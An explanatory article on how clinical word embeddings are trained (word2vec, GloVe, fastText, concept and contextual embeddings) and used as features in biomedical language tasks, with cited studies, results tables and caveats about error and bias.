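# Clinical word embeddings: their use in biomedical language processing and the harm their errors can do

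## What clinical word embeddings are and how they are trained

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. Software computes the list from the contexts in which the word appears across a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Clinical word embeddings are trained on hospital notes, biomedical papers and insurance records, and they cover diseases, drugs, procedures and the abbreviations clinicians use for them. Programs use the vectors to extract diagnoses from free text, sort patients into groups or search the medical literature. The approach spread quickly after 2013, when researchers at Google published the word2vec method. Later methods also produce vectors for whole passages and for coded medical concepts.

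The numbers in a word's vector are calculated from which other words clinicians and authors wrote near it, and nobody checks them one by one against a textbook. Nearby words are often a good guide to medical meaning. When they mislead, the vector contains an error that can pass into any program that uses it, so the details of training matter to anyone concerned with harm to patients.

### From words to numbers

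Machine-learning programs work on numbers, so the words in a clinical note must first be converted to numbers. The simplest method is to give each word a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 at that word's position in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each vector has 49,999 zeros. Every word is equally far from every other, so "dyspnea" is no closer to "breathlessness" than to "umbrella", and what a classifier learns about "dyspnea" from a thousand notes does not carry over to "breathlessness".

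Word embeddings rely on the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris put forward in 1954: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. "Dyspnea" and "breathlessness" both occur near "exertion", "oxygen" and "lying flat", so a program can learn that they are related without a dictionary. Each word is represented by a short, dense vector, usually 50 to 500 numbers long according to Khattak, Jeblee and colleagues in *A survey of word embeddings for clinical text*.

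### Skip-gram with negative sampling

Word2vec has two training methods. Continuous bag-of-words predicts a word from its neighbors, and skip-gram predicts the neighbors from the word. The original version of skip-gram compares each prediction with every word in the vocabulary, which often has 100,000 to 10 million words. To avoid this, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) combined skip-gram with a shortcut called negative sampling in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*.

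Training begins by cutting the text into pairs. Take the fragment "patient denies chest pain or dyspnea" and a context window of two words on each side. With "pain" at the center, the window gives four pairs: pain–denies, pain–chest, pain–or and pain–dyspnea. Sliding the window along the whole fragment gives eighteen. (A note about a patient who did have chest pain and dyspnea would yield the pair pain–dyspnea just the same.)

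For each real pair the program then draws a few words at random, say "invoice" and "Tuesday", and treats pain–invoice and pain–Tuesday as false pairs. These are the negative samples. The task is to tell real pairs from false ones, and for a single real pair the program tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\log \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log \sigma(-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i)$$

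Here **w** is the vector of the center word, **c** is the vector of the neighbor that occurred in the text, and **c**₁ to **c**ₖ are the vectors of the *k* random words. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which is used as the estimated probability that a pair came from the text. A dot product of 2 gives 0.88, and one of −2 gives 0.12. The first term therefore pushes the real pair toward a large dot product, and the sum pushes the false pairs toward small or negative ones.

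Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the center word and one for when it is context. All the vectors start as random numbers. Training adjusts them slightly for each pair of center and context words, over billions of words of text. Words that share many neighbors end up close together because training moves them toward the same context vectors. Most applications keep only the center vectors.

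The false pairs are essential. Goldberg and Levy (2014) pointed out in *word2vec Explained* that without them the program could reach a perfect score by making all vectors identical, with a dot product of about 40 for every pair. They also answered "We don't really know" to the question of why the method gives good word representations.

Several smaller settings shape the outcome as well:

- Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 negative samples useful for small training sets and 2 to 5 enough for large ones.
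- They drew the random words in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 16 times as common as another comes up only 8 times as often.
- They discarded many occurrences of very frequent words. Under their formula, with its usual threshold, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences.
- The word2vec software varies the window at random up to its maximum size, which gives near neighbors more weight than distant ones.

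Goldberg and Levy noted that the software discards frequent words before it forms the word pairs, so the window reaches more distant words and the similarities become more topical. In a clinical note, the resulting vectors tend to reflect what a passage is about more than a word's exact role in its sentence.

### What the dot products converge to

A second analysis by the same two researchers gives the clearest account of what the numbers contain. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, collected every term of the training objective that involves one particular pair of words. Write #(w,c) for the number of times word and context occur together, #(w) and #(c) for their separate totals, |D| for the number of all pairs, and x for the dot product **w**·**c**. The part of the objective that depends on x is

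$$\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x) + k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero and solving gives

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a collection of notes yields a million pairs, with "metformin" as the center word in 1,000 of them and "diabetes" as the context in 2,000. By chance, the two would occur together twice. If they actually occur together 200 times, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. With five negative samples, the ideal dot product is 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0.

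Nothing in the formula refers to medicine. Metformin treats diabetes, but the vectors would be the same if metformin caused diabetes and doctors wrote the two words together just as often.

The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair independently, and a few hundred are far too few. Training instead produces an approximation, and Levy and Goldberg showed that it penalizes errors on frequent pairs more than errors on infrequent ones. The fit is therefore closer for a common drug than for a rare disease, which also has fewer observations to learn from.

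### Measuring how alike two vectors are

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors **u** and **v**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose "aspirin" has the vector (2, 1, 2) and "ibuprofen" has (1, 2, 2). Their dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each has length √9 = 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/(3×3), or about 0.89. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), and is 0 for vectors at right angles. It ignores length, so doubling every number in one vector doesn't change it.

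A high value means that two words appear in similar contexts, but their meanings may differ or even be opposite.

### GloVe and fastText

GloVe, developed at Stanford by Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), is another method from the same period that is still in use. It counts how often each pair of words occurs together in the entire collection, instead of predicting words as word2vec does. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a correction for each word, is close to the logarithm of their count. Pairs that occur fewer than 100 times get less weight in the fit. The idea came from comparing how likely a word is to appear near each of two others. In a collection of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" was about twelve times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice", and the difference for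 "water" was small. Khattak and colleagues found neither GloVe nor word2vec clearly better, since results depend on the data and the task.

Word2vec and GloVe have no vector for a word that was missing from their training text, and they treat a misspelling as a separate word. FastText addresses this weakness, which matters more in hospitals. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, kept the skip-gram objective but built each word's vector by adding up vectors for its fragments of three to six letters. The misspelling "diabtes" shares five of its seven three-letter fragments with "diabetes" (counting the markers that fastText adds at the start and end of a word), so its vector is close to that of the correct spelling even if the misspelling never appeared in the training text. In the paper's English tests, agreement with human similarity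 ratings rose from 43 to 47 on a set of rare words and fell from 72 to 71 on a set of common ones.

### Vectors for medical concepts

All three methods assign vectors to written words, but medicine often has several terms for the same concept. "Heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" would get separate vectors. Medical terminologies are curated catalogues that list such synonyms under a single concept, along with its code and often its relations to other concepts. SNOMED CT covers clinical findings and procedures in health records, ICD-10 covers diagnoses and RxNorm covers medications. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) of the US National Library of Medicine links such catalogues and assigns each concept one identifier across all of them. It also records relations between concepts, such as which agents cause which conditions.

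A concept embedding assigns a vector to each medical code. The best-known set is cui2vec, which Beam, Kompa and colleagues (2020) described in *Clinical Concept Embeddings Learned from Massive Sources of Multimodal Medical Data*. They built it from insurance claims for 60 million people, 20 million clinical notes and 1.7 million journal articles. They first translated everything into UMLS identifiers, so that "a lung injury in a preterm infant" became "a C0024109 C3263722 in a C0021294". Then they counted which identifiers occurred together. For articles, they counted identifiers that appeared in the same ten-word window. For claims, they counted patients who had both codes within 30 days, and they also used a 30-day period for notes. From the combined counts they computed PMI, set negative values to zero and compressed the table to 500 numbers per concept with a standard matrix method.

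The combined vectors cover 108,477 concepts, most of which appear in only one of the three sources. Beam and colleagues tested whether the cosine similarity of pairs with a known relation exceeded that of 95% of random pairs of the same types. With the combined vectors, 57% of drug–condition pairs and 46% of cause–effect pairs passed. With vectors from journal articles alone, 84% and 83% passed. The gap is a reason to doubt that more data of mixed kinds is always better, though it doesn't prove that claims and notes made the vectors worse, because the two tests cover different sets of concepts. In claims data, two codes billed for the same patient within a month may reflect a shared disease, a side effect or a routine check-up.

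### Vectors that depend on the sentence

Word2vec, GloVe, fastText and cui2vec produce static embeddings, which give each word or concept the same vector wherever it appears. "Discharge" has one vector in both "discharge from the wound" and "discharge on Friday", and that vector blends the two senses. Contextual embeddings compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, based on the text around it.

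Most clinical word embeddings are built on BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, a neural network that reads a whole passage at once and updates each word's vector, layer by layer, with information from the other words. It is trained to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from the remaining text on both sides. BioBERT is BERT trained further on biomedical papers. Clinical BERT, which Emily Alsentzer and colleagues published in 2019, is BioBERT trained further on about two million hospital notes. Another group released a different model called ClinicalBERT the same year, and people still confuse the two.

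More recent encoders read much longer passages. *Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025) and *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) both started from ModernBERT, a general-purpose successor to BERT that accepts 8,192 tokens where BERT accepts 512. Sounack and colleagues compared the new encoders with the old on five tasks, two of which appear below: recognizing 14 patient conditions in hospital notes ("phenotype"), and finding names, dates and other identifying details in nursing notes ("de-identification"). The scores are F1 values out of 100, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of findings that are correct.

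| Encoder | Medical training text | Longest input (tokens) | Phenotype | De-identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | Biomedical papers | 512 | 26.6 | 74.3 |
| Clinical BERT | Biomedical papers, hospital notes | 512 | 25.8 | 74.2 |
| Clinical-BigBird | Hospital notes | 4,096 | 26.5 | 71.2 |
| Clinical-Longformer | Hospital notes | 4,096 | 46.4 | 82.3 |
| ModernBERT (base) | None added | 8,192 | 48.4 | 78.3 |
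| Clinical ModernBERT | Paper abstracts, hospital notes, medical codes | 8,192 | 54.9 | 44.4 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT (base) | Biomedical papers, 20 clinical datasets | 8,192 | 58.1 | 82.7 |

ModernBERT, with no added medical training, beat every older clinical encoder at recognizing conditions. Further training on medical text added about ten points. Part of the progress since 2019 therefore comes from better general design and longer inputs, though Clinical-BigBird's score shows that length alone is not enough. On a third task, classifying interactions between chemicals and proteins in paper abstracts, BioClinical ModernBERT led BioBERT by only 0.4 points.

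### Vectors for whole passages

A search program needs one vector per passage so that it can compare a question with millions of documents by cosine similarity. The obvious method, averaging the word vectors from a BERT-type model, works badly. In *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*, Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 12 medical search tasks. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Clinical BERT scored 0.05, while GTE, a general-purpose model, scored 0.41.

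What GTE has and Clinical BERT lacks is contrastive training, which teaches the model directly which texts belong together. Khodadad and colleagues applied it to medical text to produce their own model, MedTE. They assembled about two million matching pairs: a paper's title with the first sentence of its abstract, the history of a patient's illness with the complaint that brought the patient to hospital, an exam question with the explanation of its answer. The software takes 1,024 pairs at a time, and for each text the partners of the other 1,023 serve as wrong answers. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

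$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j^{+})/\tau)}$$

*N* is the number of pairs in the batch, zᵢ is the vector of a text, zᵢ⁺ is the vector of its partner, and sim is cosine similarity. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when each text is much closer to its own partner than to the partners of other texts.

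MedTE scored 0.45 in search. Its lead over GTE is small compared with the variation between tasks, and many of the queries were paraphrases that another language model wrote, which are easier to match than a hurried clinician's question. Neither caveat is enough to explain the large gap between models with and without contrastive training.

Contrastive training poses a particular problem in medicine because the answers it treats as wrong within a batch can be right. *MedHEB* (2026), a benchmark for medical search across text, images and scans, gives the example of two normal chest X-rays, which match clinically but which the basic loss pushes apart. The benchmark's own baseline model is trained with a margin to handle such cases.

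### The training text and its peculiarities

Most of the training data for clinical word embeddings comes from scientific literature, insurance claims and hospital notes. The literature is plentiful and well edited, and comes mainly from PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, and PubMed Central, its full-text companion. Insurance claims cover enormous numbers of people but contain only codes. Hospital notes are closest to the text that clinical programs must process, but privacy law makes them hard to obtain.

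Because clinical text is scarce, researchers rely heavily on records from one hospital. MIMIC is a collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, open to researchers who complete a course and sign an agreement. Its third version, MIMIC-III, holds intensive-care data from 2001 to 2012 (Kalyan and Sangeetha, 2019, *SECNLP*). Sounack and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence by gathering 20 clinical datasets from several countries, but MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV still made up over 95% of their clinical text. One institution's patients, habits and abbreviations therefore strongly influence models that other hospitals may use.

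MIMIC also replaces names, dates and places with generic tags, so a model trained on it rarely sees a realistic name. Sounack and colleagues argue that this makes models worse at de-identification and that their more varied sources helped. The table above only partly supports this. Clinical ModernBERT, whose notes came from MIMIC, scored only 44.4, but Clinical-Longformer scored 82.3 with MIMIC notes alone.

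Clinical notes are written differently from research papers. In *Benchmark for Evaluation of Danish Clinical Word Embeddings*, Laursen, Pedersen and colleagues describe records full of spelling errors and rare words, in a mix of Danish, Latin and English, sometimes reduced to a string of keywords with no grammar. Abbreviations are often ambiguous. For example, "all" can stand for allergy or acute lymphocytic leukemia, and it is also an ordinary English word. Routine text cleaning can increase the ambiguity. Khattak and colleagues warn that lowercasing the text turns ADD (attention deficit disorder) into "add", so the disorder and the verb share one vector.

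Clinicians also copy passages from one note into the next. The PMI formula treats a sentence pasted into thirty daily notes as thirty independent observations, even though it describes one patient. Laursen and colleagues removed duplicates before training on nearly 300,000 Danish health records, which left 1.4 billion tokens. Copied passages that someone has lightly edited are harder to catch than exact duplicates, which are easy to remove.

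### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Most new work no longer uses word2vec, GloVe or the original fastText. It uses contextual encoders for classification and extraction, and contrastively trained text embeddings for search. Both work alongside large language models. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, an embedding model fetches passages and a language model writes an answer from them.

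The newest text embeddings are built from large generative models. The baseline in *MedHEB* adapts the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which handles images as well as words. By comparison, BERT's base version has 110 million parameters. *BioHiCL* (2026) uses the subject headings that librarians assign to PubMed articles as the training signal for a biomedical search model. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) pairs a powerful encoder for documents with a lightweight one for queries to keep searches fast.

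Static vectors are still used where computing power or data is limited. Laursen and colleagues recommend them for quick tasks, such as expanding a one-word search of a patient's record to include the word's nearest neighbors, and note that doctors without machine-learning training find them easier to work with. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) of Stanford released new vectors by retraining GloVe on recent text, partly because the 2014 vectors have no entry for "covid". The new vectors did better at finding names in recent news and slightly worse on older tests of word similarity. Vectors trained only on MIMIC-III have the same gap, since its notes end in 2012, before the pandemic.

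## How embeddings are used as features in biomedical language tasks

Word vectors are seldom the end product. Most programs pass them to a second model, which learns a task from examples that people have labeled with the right answer, such as radiology reports marked "fracture" or "no fracture". The numbers this second model takes as input are its features. The table lists the main uses in medicine. (Embeddings also drive search, including the search step in RAG.)

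| Use | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names | The words of a sentence | A label for each word: drug, disease or neither |
| Extracting relations | A sentence with two names marked | The relation between them, such as "drug causes symptom", or none |
| Expanding abbreviations | An abbreviation and the words around it | Its full form |
| Classifying notes | A whole note | A category, such as "current smoker" |
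| Predicting outcomes | A patient's notes, codes and test results so far | A probability, for example of readmission within 30 days |
| Detecting side effects | Notes and medication lists of many patients | Pairs of drugs and symptoms for experts to review |
| Finding similar patients | One patient's record | Other patients' records, ranked by similarity |

Name finding and relation extraction often run one after the other. In "Rash appeared two days after starting amoxicillin", a name finder labels "rash" as a symptom and "amoxicillin" as a drug. A relation extractor then checks whether the sentence links the rash to the drug. If the name finder misses the drug, the relation extractor misses the link too. Dandala, Joopudi and colleagues (2020), in *Extraction of Information Related to Drug Safety Surveillance*, modeled both steps jointly. They used notes because the coded fields of health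 records often leave out side effects that clinicians describe in text.

### Ways of feeding vectors to a model

A note may have 50 words or 5,000, but many classifiers need an input of fixed length. The simplest solution is to average the word vectors:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{x}_i$$

Here *M* is the number of words in the note and **x**ᵢ is the vector of the *i*th word. If each word vector has 100 numbers, the average also has 100, whatever the note's length. Averaging is fast and works with almost any classifier, but it discards word order. "Chest pain, no dyspnea" and "dyspnea, no chest pain" contain the same four words, so they have the same average and the classifier gives both the same answer.

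A recurrent network preserves word order. It processes the vectors one at a time and updates an internal state after each, so "not" can change the effect of the word that follows. The most common type in clinical work is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which can carry information across long passages. BERT-type encoders also take word order into account.

Developers can also append other features to an embedding. A model that predicts readmission might take as input the few hundred numbers in a note's embedding, followed by the patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results.

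Another choice is whether to let training on the labeled notes change the vectors. If the vectors are frozen, only the classifier learns, so a hospital can compute them once and reuse them for many tasks. In *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026), for example, frozen language models convert each aspect of a patient's record into one vector.

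The alternative is fine-tuning, in which training adjusts the vectors, or the encoder that produces them, along with the classifier. Fine-tuning tends to help when labeled notes are plentiful. With few notes, it can damage static vectors, because it changes only the vectors of words that occur in those notes. If "dyspnea" occurs and "breathlessness" doesn't, training can separate two vectors that started close together.

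### Why pre-trained vectors help when labels are scarce

Suppose a hospital has 100 labeled notes and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. A simple classifier based on word counts needs a weight for every word, and for most words the 100 notes provide no evidence. If the classifier instead uses the average of a note's word vectors, each with 100 numbers, it needs only 100 weights. It can also handle words absent from the labeled notes if their vectors are close to those of words that are present. Training the vectors requires only unlabeled text, so it takes no expert time.

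*Adapting State-of-the-Art Deep Language Models to Clinical Information Extraction Systems* (Zhou, Suominen and Gedeon, 2019) describes a system that uses a nurse's shift-change report to fill in a form with 37 headings. The training set had 101 reports, which an experienced nurse had invented for research, and some headings had only one example.

One study first extended general English vectors with health-related text. The difficulty was adding new medical words without disturbing the vectors of existing words. Each new word started at the average of the vectors in its sentence and was then adjusted in large steps, with an initial learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.2. For existing words, the initial rate equaled the share of new words in the vocabulary. If 2% of the words were new, the rate for existing words started at 0.02, a tenth of the rate for new ones.

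The domain-specific vectors raised the macro-averaged F1, which counts rare and common headings equally, by 3.4%. Reusing weights from a model trained to label other text added another 7.1%. The final score was only 41.6%, so pre-trained vectors reduced the need for labels but were far from eliminating it.

### The Mayo Clinic comparison

Hospitals rarely share their notes, so it matters whether vectors trained on clinical text work better than free ones trained on news or Wikipedia. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Word Embeddings for the Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, tested this at the Mayo Clinic with four sets of static vectors. They trained one set on the clinic's notes about 113,000 patients and another on 1.25 million articles from PubMed Central. For the other two, they used ready-made GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text, and ready-made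 word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

They tried each set on four tasks:

- **Fractures:** decide whether a radiology report from the Mayo Clinic describes a fracture of the hand, finger or wrist (1,000 reports).
- **Smoking:** sort discharge records from another hospital group by the patient's smoking status (389 records).
- **Drug interactions:** decide whether a sentence describes an interaction between two drugs (5,716 pairs).
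- **Literature search:** find articles relevant to a patient's case, after adding each query word's five nearest neighbors to the query (30 cases).

For fractures and smoking, they averaged the word vectors and passed the result to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. For drug interactions, they added the vectors to an existing set of features. The scores below are F1 values from 0 to 1, except for search, where the score is higher when relevant articles appear near the top of the list.

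| Task | No embeddings | Mayo notes | PubMed Central | GloVe | Google News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 0.609 | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.950 | 0.823 |
| Smoking | 0.539 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.884 | 0.897 |
| Drug interactions | 0.760 | 0.789 | 0.788 | 0.787 | 0.790 |
| Literature search | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.238 |

No set of vectors was best on every task. Vectors trained on the clinic's own notes did best on the clinic's reports, as expected, but GloVe came close and beat the vectors trained on medical literature on both classification tasks. The Google News vectors were the worst on fractures but the best on drug interactions. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary words such as "interact" determine whether a sentence describes an interaction, and that news text covers those words well.

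Most of these gaps are small, and Google News's lead on drug interactions was not statistically significant. For these tasks, having vectors probably mattered more than which text they came from. The word-count baseline's score of 0.609 is low for a task in which most positive reports presumably contain the word "fracture", so the baseline was probably weak and the benefit of vectors may be overstated. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the four sets differed in length (60 to 300 numbers per word) and GloVe uses a different training method.

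Wang and colleagues also compared the vectors' similarities with expert judgments on four sets of medical term pairs, and the vectors from clinical notes agreed best on all four. On the largest set, with 566 pairs, the correlation was 0.44 for vectors from the Mayo notes and 0.15 for those from Google News. Yet the two performed almost equally well as features for classifying smoking status. Agreement with experts about individual words is therefore a poor guide to how useful vectors will be as features.

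The search task shows that a word's nearest neighbors can be poor search terms. For a query about a 78-year-old man with black stools, the program expanded "male" to "female gentleman lady caucasian man". These words occur in the same position in clinical notes, but adding "female" to a search about a man doesn't help. Two of the four search measures got worse with every set of vectors.

More recent work also finds that training on medical text does not guarantee better features. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) compares six embedding models on records of oral lesions. Four biomedical BERT models all did worse than all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose embedding model, which reached 81% accuracy. OpenAI's largest embedding model did best. According to the paper, the vectors must separate the relevant categories, whatever text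 the model was trained on. Contrastive training probably also helps, since the general-purpose models use it and BERT models normally don't.

### Detecting falls in nursing and medical notes

Falls are the largest category of incident reports in hospitals. Searching for the word "fall" alone is a poor way to find them because it also occurs in phrases like "blood pressure fall" and "patient did not fall". For *Fall Detection in EHR using Word Embeddings and Deep Learning* (2019), dos Santos, Silva and colleagues collected 1,078 progress notes from a public hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Nursing students marked the notes that described a fall, which were about a third of the total. The researchers then fed word vectors in sequence to an LSTM, trying 12 sets of vectors one at a time.

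The best embeddings, fastText vectors trained on the hospital's own notes, gave an F1 of 0.90. A random forest, which combines many decision trees by taking their majority prediction, scored 0.73 from word counts, and a support vector machine scored 0.60. FastText vectors trained on general Portuguese text reached 0.89, so the choice of training text again made little difference among the best systems. The best systems' scores also varied widely between test rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

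The comparison can't separate the benefit of the embeddings from that of the LSTM, because the older classifiers received no word vectors. Dos Santos and colleagues write that such classifiers cannot process word vectors, but the Mayo Clinic team had given averaged vectors to a support vector machine a year earlier.

A larger problem is that every patient in the study had a reported fall, whereas hospitals record only 2.3 to 7 falls per 1,000 patient-days. A classifier might find 90% of the notes that describe a fall and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. About 90% of its alerts would be correct if a third of the notes described falls, but only about 8% would be if 5 notes in 1,000 did. Dos Santos and colleagues call for training on a more realistic mix of notes before anyone uses the method on a ward.

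### Expanding abbreviations in Malaysia

In Malaysian discharge summaries, "MR" can mean "modified release" (of a drug), "mitral regurgitation" (a leaking heart valve) or "mister". Mohd Sulaiman, Bulgiba and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, built a system that detects abbreviations and then chooses between their meanings. It is meant for MyHarmony, the health ministry's program that extracts diagnoses, procedures and drugs from notes for national statistics.

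Researchers building a system to identify the meanings of clinical abbreviations trained word2vec on 29,895 discharge summaries, producing 100-number vectors for 24,352 words. For comparison, they used general fastText vectors, which have 300 numbers for each of about a million words. Eleven medical graduates spent three months marking the abbreviations in 1,102 summaries, mostly from cardiology. To choose a meaning, the system averages the vectors of the abbreviation and the words in a five-word window, then passes the result to a classifier.

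The small local vectors did better than the large general ones. With a decision tree as the classifier, the F1 score for detecting abbreviations in cardiology was 0.95 with local vectors, 0.92 with fastText and 0.72 with hand-written features such as word length and punctuation. For choosing the meaning of "MR", the local vectors scored 0.99 and fastText 0.88. The local vectors scored only 0.64 for "PR", which usually stands for "pulse rate" and meant "pulmonary regurgitation" in only six examples.

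When the team applied the cardiology detector to summaries from general medicine, its F-score fell from 0.95 to 0.85, which they attributed to abbreviations new to the classifier. The word vectors came from the whole collection, including general medicine, so the problem was probably in the classifier, whose labeled examples all came from cardiology. With hand-written features, the F-score fell to 0.19. Embeddings therefore made the system more robust to a change of specialty, but a hospital that relied on the cardiology score would still have overestimated how well the detector worked in general medicine.

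The team chose static vectors because they run on an ordinary processor, whereas BERT-type models and large language models need specialized hardware. At publication, the team was integrating the system into MyHarmony.

### Searching Danish notes for side effects

Drug regulators learn about side effects mainly from voluntary reports, and many cases go unreported. Hospital notes contain more evidence, but most programs for extracting it depend on English dictionaries or labeled text. *Language-agnostic pharmacovigilant text mining to elicit side effects from clinical notes* (Kaas-Hansen, Placido and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for Danish that needs neither. The researchers used 10.8 million notes from 2.9 million admissions to 12 hospitals.

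Their method reverses the usual prediction. Instead of asking which symptoms follow from a drug, it starts with a word from the notes, such as "tremor", and estimates which drugs the patient was already taking on arrival. It works in five steps:

1. Train fastText on the notes, so that each term has a vector of 256 numbers.
2. Take the notes from the first 48 hours of each admission. Remove common words and personal names, and drop the five words after a negation, so that "no tremor" doesn't count as tremor.
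3. For each of 10,270 drugs and drug pairs, train a small neural network to estimate from a term's vector whether the patient was taking that drug or pair.
4. Keep only the networks whose estimates are accurate enough, which left 3,945.
5. Enter the name of a side effect and rank the drugs by how far the estimated odds exceed the odds in the whole patient population.

Kaas-Hansen and colleagues entered 23 side effects from a rating scale for psychiatric drugs and, for each, reviewed the five single drugs and five drug pairs most strongly linked to it. Counting each drug in a pair separately gave 345 links between a drug and a side effect. They judged 186 (54%) clinically meaningful and the other 159 spurious.

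Of the 186 "clinically meaningful" links, only 28 (8% of all the links) were possible side effects that the Danish drug information didn't list. The other 158 were either known side effects or products of two kinds of bias. In indication bias, a drug is linked to the condition it treats, such as an antidepressant to "depression". In protopathic bias, a drug is linked to a disease because doctors prescribe it for early symptoms while the disease is still undiagnosed. Of the 115 drug pairs, 16 may have an unknown interaction and two have a known one.

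The reviewers found the 28 candidates biologically plausible, but the study didn't confirm them. The reviewers agreed only moderately on some judgments. A yield of 8% is still useful for shortening a list of thousands of combinations, and Kaas-Hansen and colleagues put it in the same range as the yield from voluntary reports. It would be far too low for a system that warned doctors directly. The researchers also found that rare spellings and variants of a term produced unreliable lists, even though fastText can build a vector for any spelling.

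In the Netherlands, Siegersma, Evers and colleagues (2022) combined word embeddings with string matching in *Development of a Pipeline for Adverse Drug Reaction Identification in Clinical Notes*.

### Predicting outcomes and finding similar patients

Outcome prediction needs one set of features for a whole patient. *Combining Structured and Free-text Electronic Medical Record Data* (Apostolova, Wang and colleagues, 2019) averages the concept embeddings of a patient's diagnosis codes into one vector, called a Patient Context Vector. The paper also trains a model to predict this vector from free-text notes, which is useful during a hospital stay, when the notes exist but staff may not yet have assigned the codes.

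Once each patient has a vector, cosine similarity can find similar patients. *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* (Datta, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses this lookup in a system called KAMELEON, tested on the MIMIC-III intensive-care records. For each hospital visit, the system finds the 50 most similar visits by other patients and keeps one or two with each outcome. A language model receives these cases along with the patient's own notes and summaries of medical knowledge, and writes a prediction with its reasoning. A text embedding turns that reasoning into 384 numbers, and a conventional classifier combines them with vital signs, diagnosis codes and other data.

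Datta and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome gets a higher score than one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. For readmission within 30 days, the full system reached 0.84, but only 0.70 without the vector of the written reasoning. For death in hospital, the full system reached 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best model without text.

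The readmission result calls for caution. The language model's own predictions were no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51, so it is surprising that a vector of its reasoning added so much. The researchers kept training and test patients apart, so overlap between the two groups can't explain the gain, but the finding needs a test on another hospital's records. Even if the gain is real, only 13% of the patients the system flagged were readmitted within 30 days, though it found 79% of those who were.

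Two visits can have similar vectors because the patients had the same disease or because both notes came from the same template, so a lookup based on vector similarity can return visits that are not medically alike.

### Cost and accuracy compared with large language models

A hospital can now ask a large language model a question in plain language, without using labeled notes. Three recent comparisons show the benefits and drawbacks of this approach.

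The University of Michigan's health system routinely uses its own classifiers to assign billing codes, including Clinical-BigBird encoders trained on its own notes. *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* (Burns, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these with GPT-4. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT models with GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap language model. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) tested 26 text embedding models and ten language models on 37 mostly non-medical tasks.

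| Comparison | Task | Embedding-based system | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Billing codes for kidney disease (accuracy, %) | 95.1 | 89.0 |
| Burns and colleagues | Billing codes for heart failure (accuracy, %) | 94.7 | 75.4 |
| Kondadadi and Ortega | Sentences that report a side effect (F1, %) | 91.1 | 76.5 |
| Kondadadi and Ortega | Whether a treatment worked (F1, %) | 88.7 | 96.7 |
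| El Assadi and colleagues | General classification (accuracy, %) | 90.8 | 85.2 |
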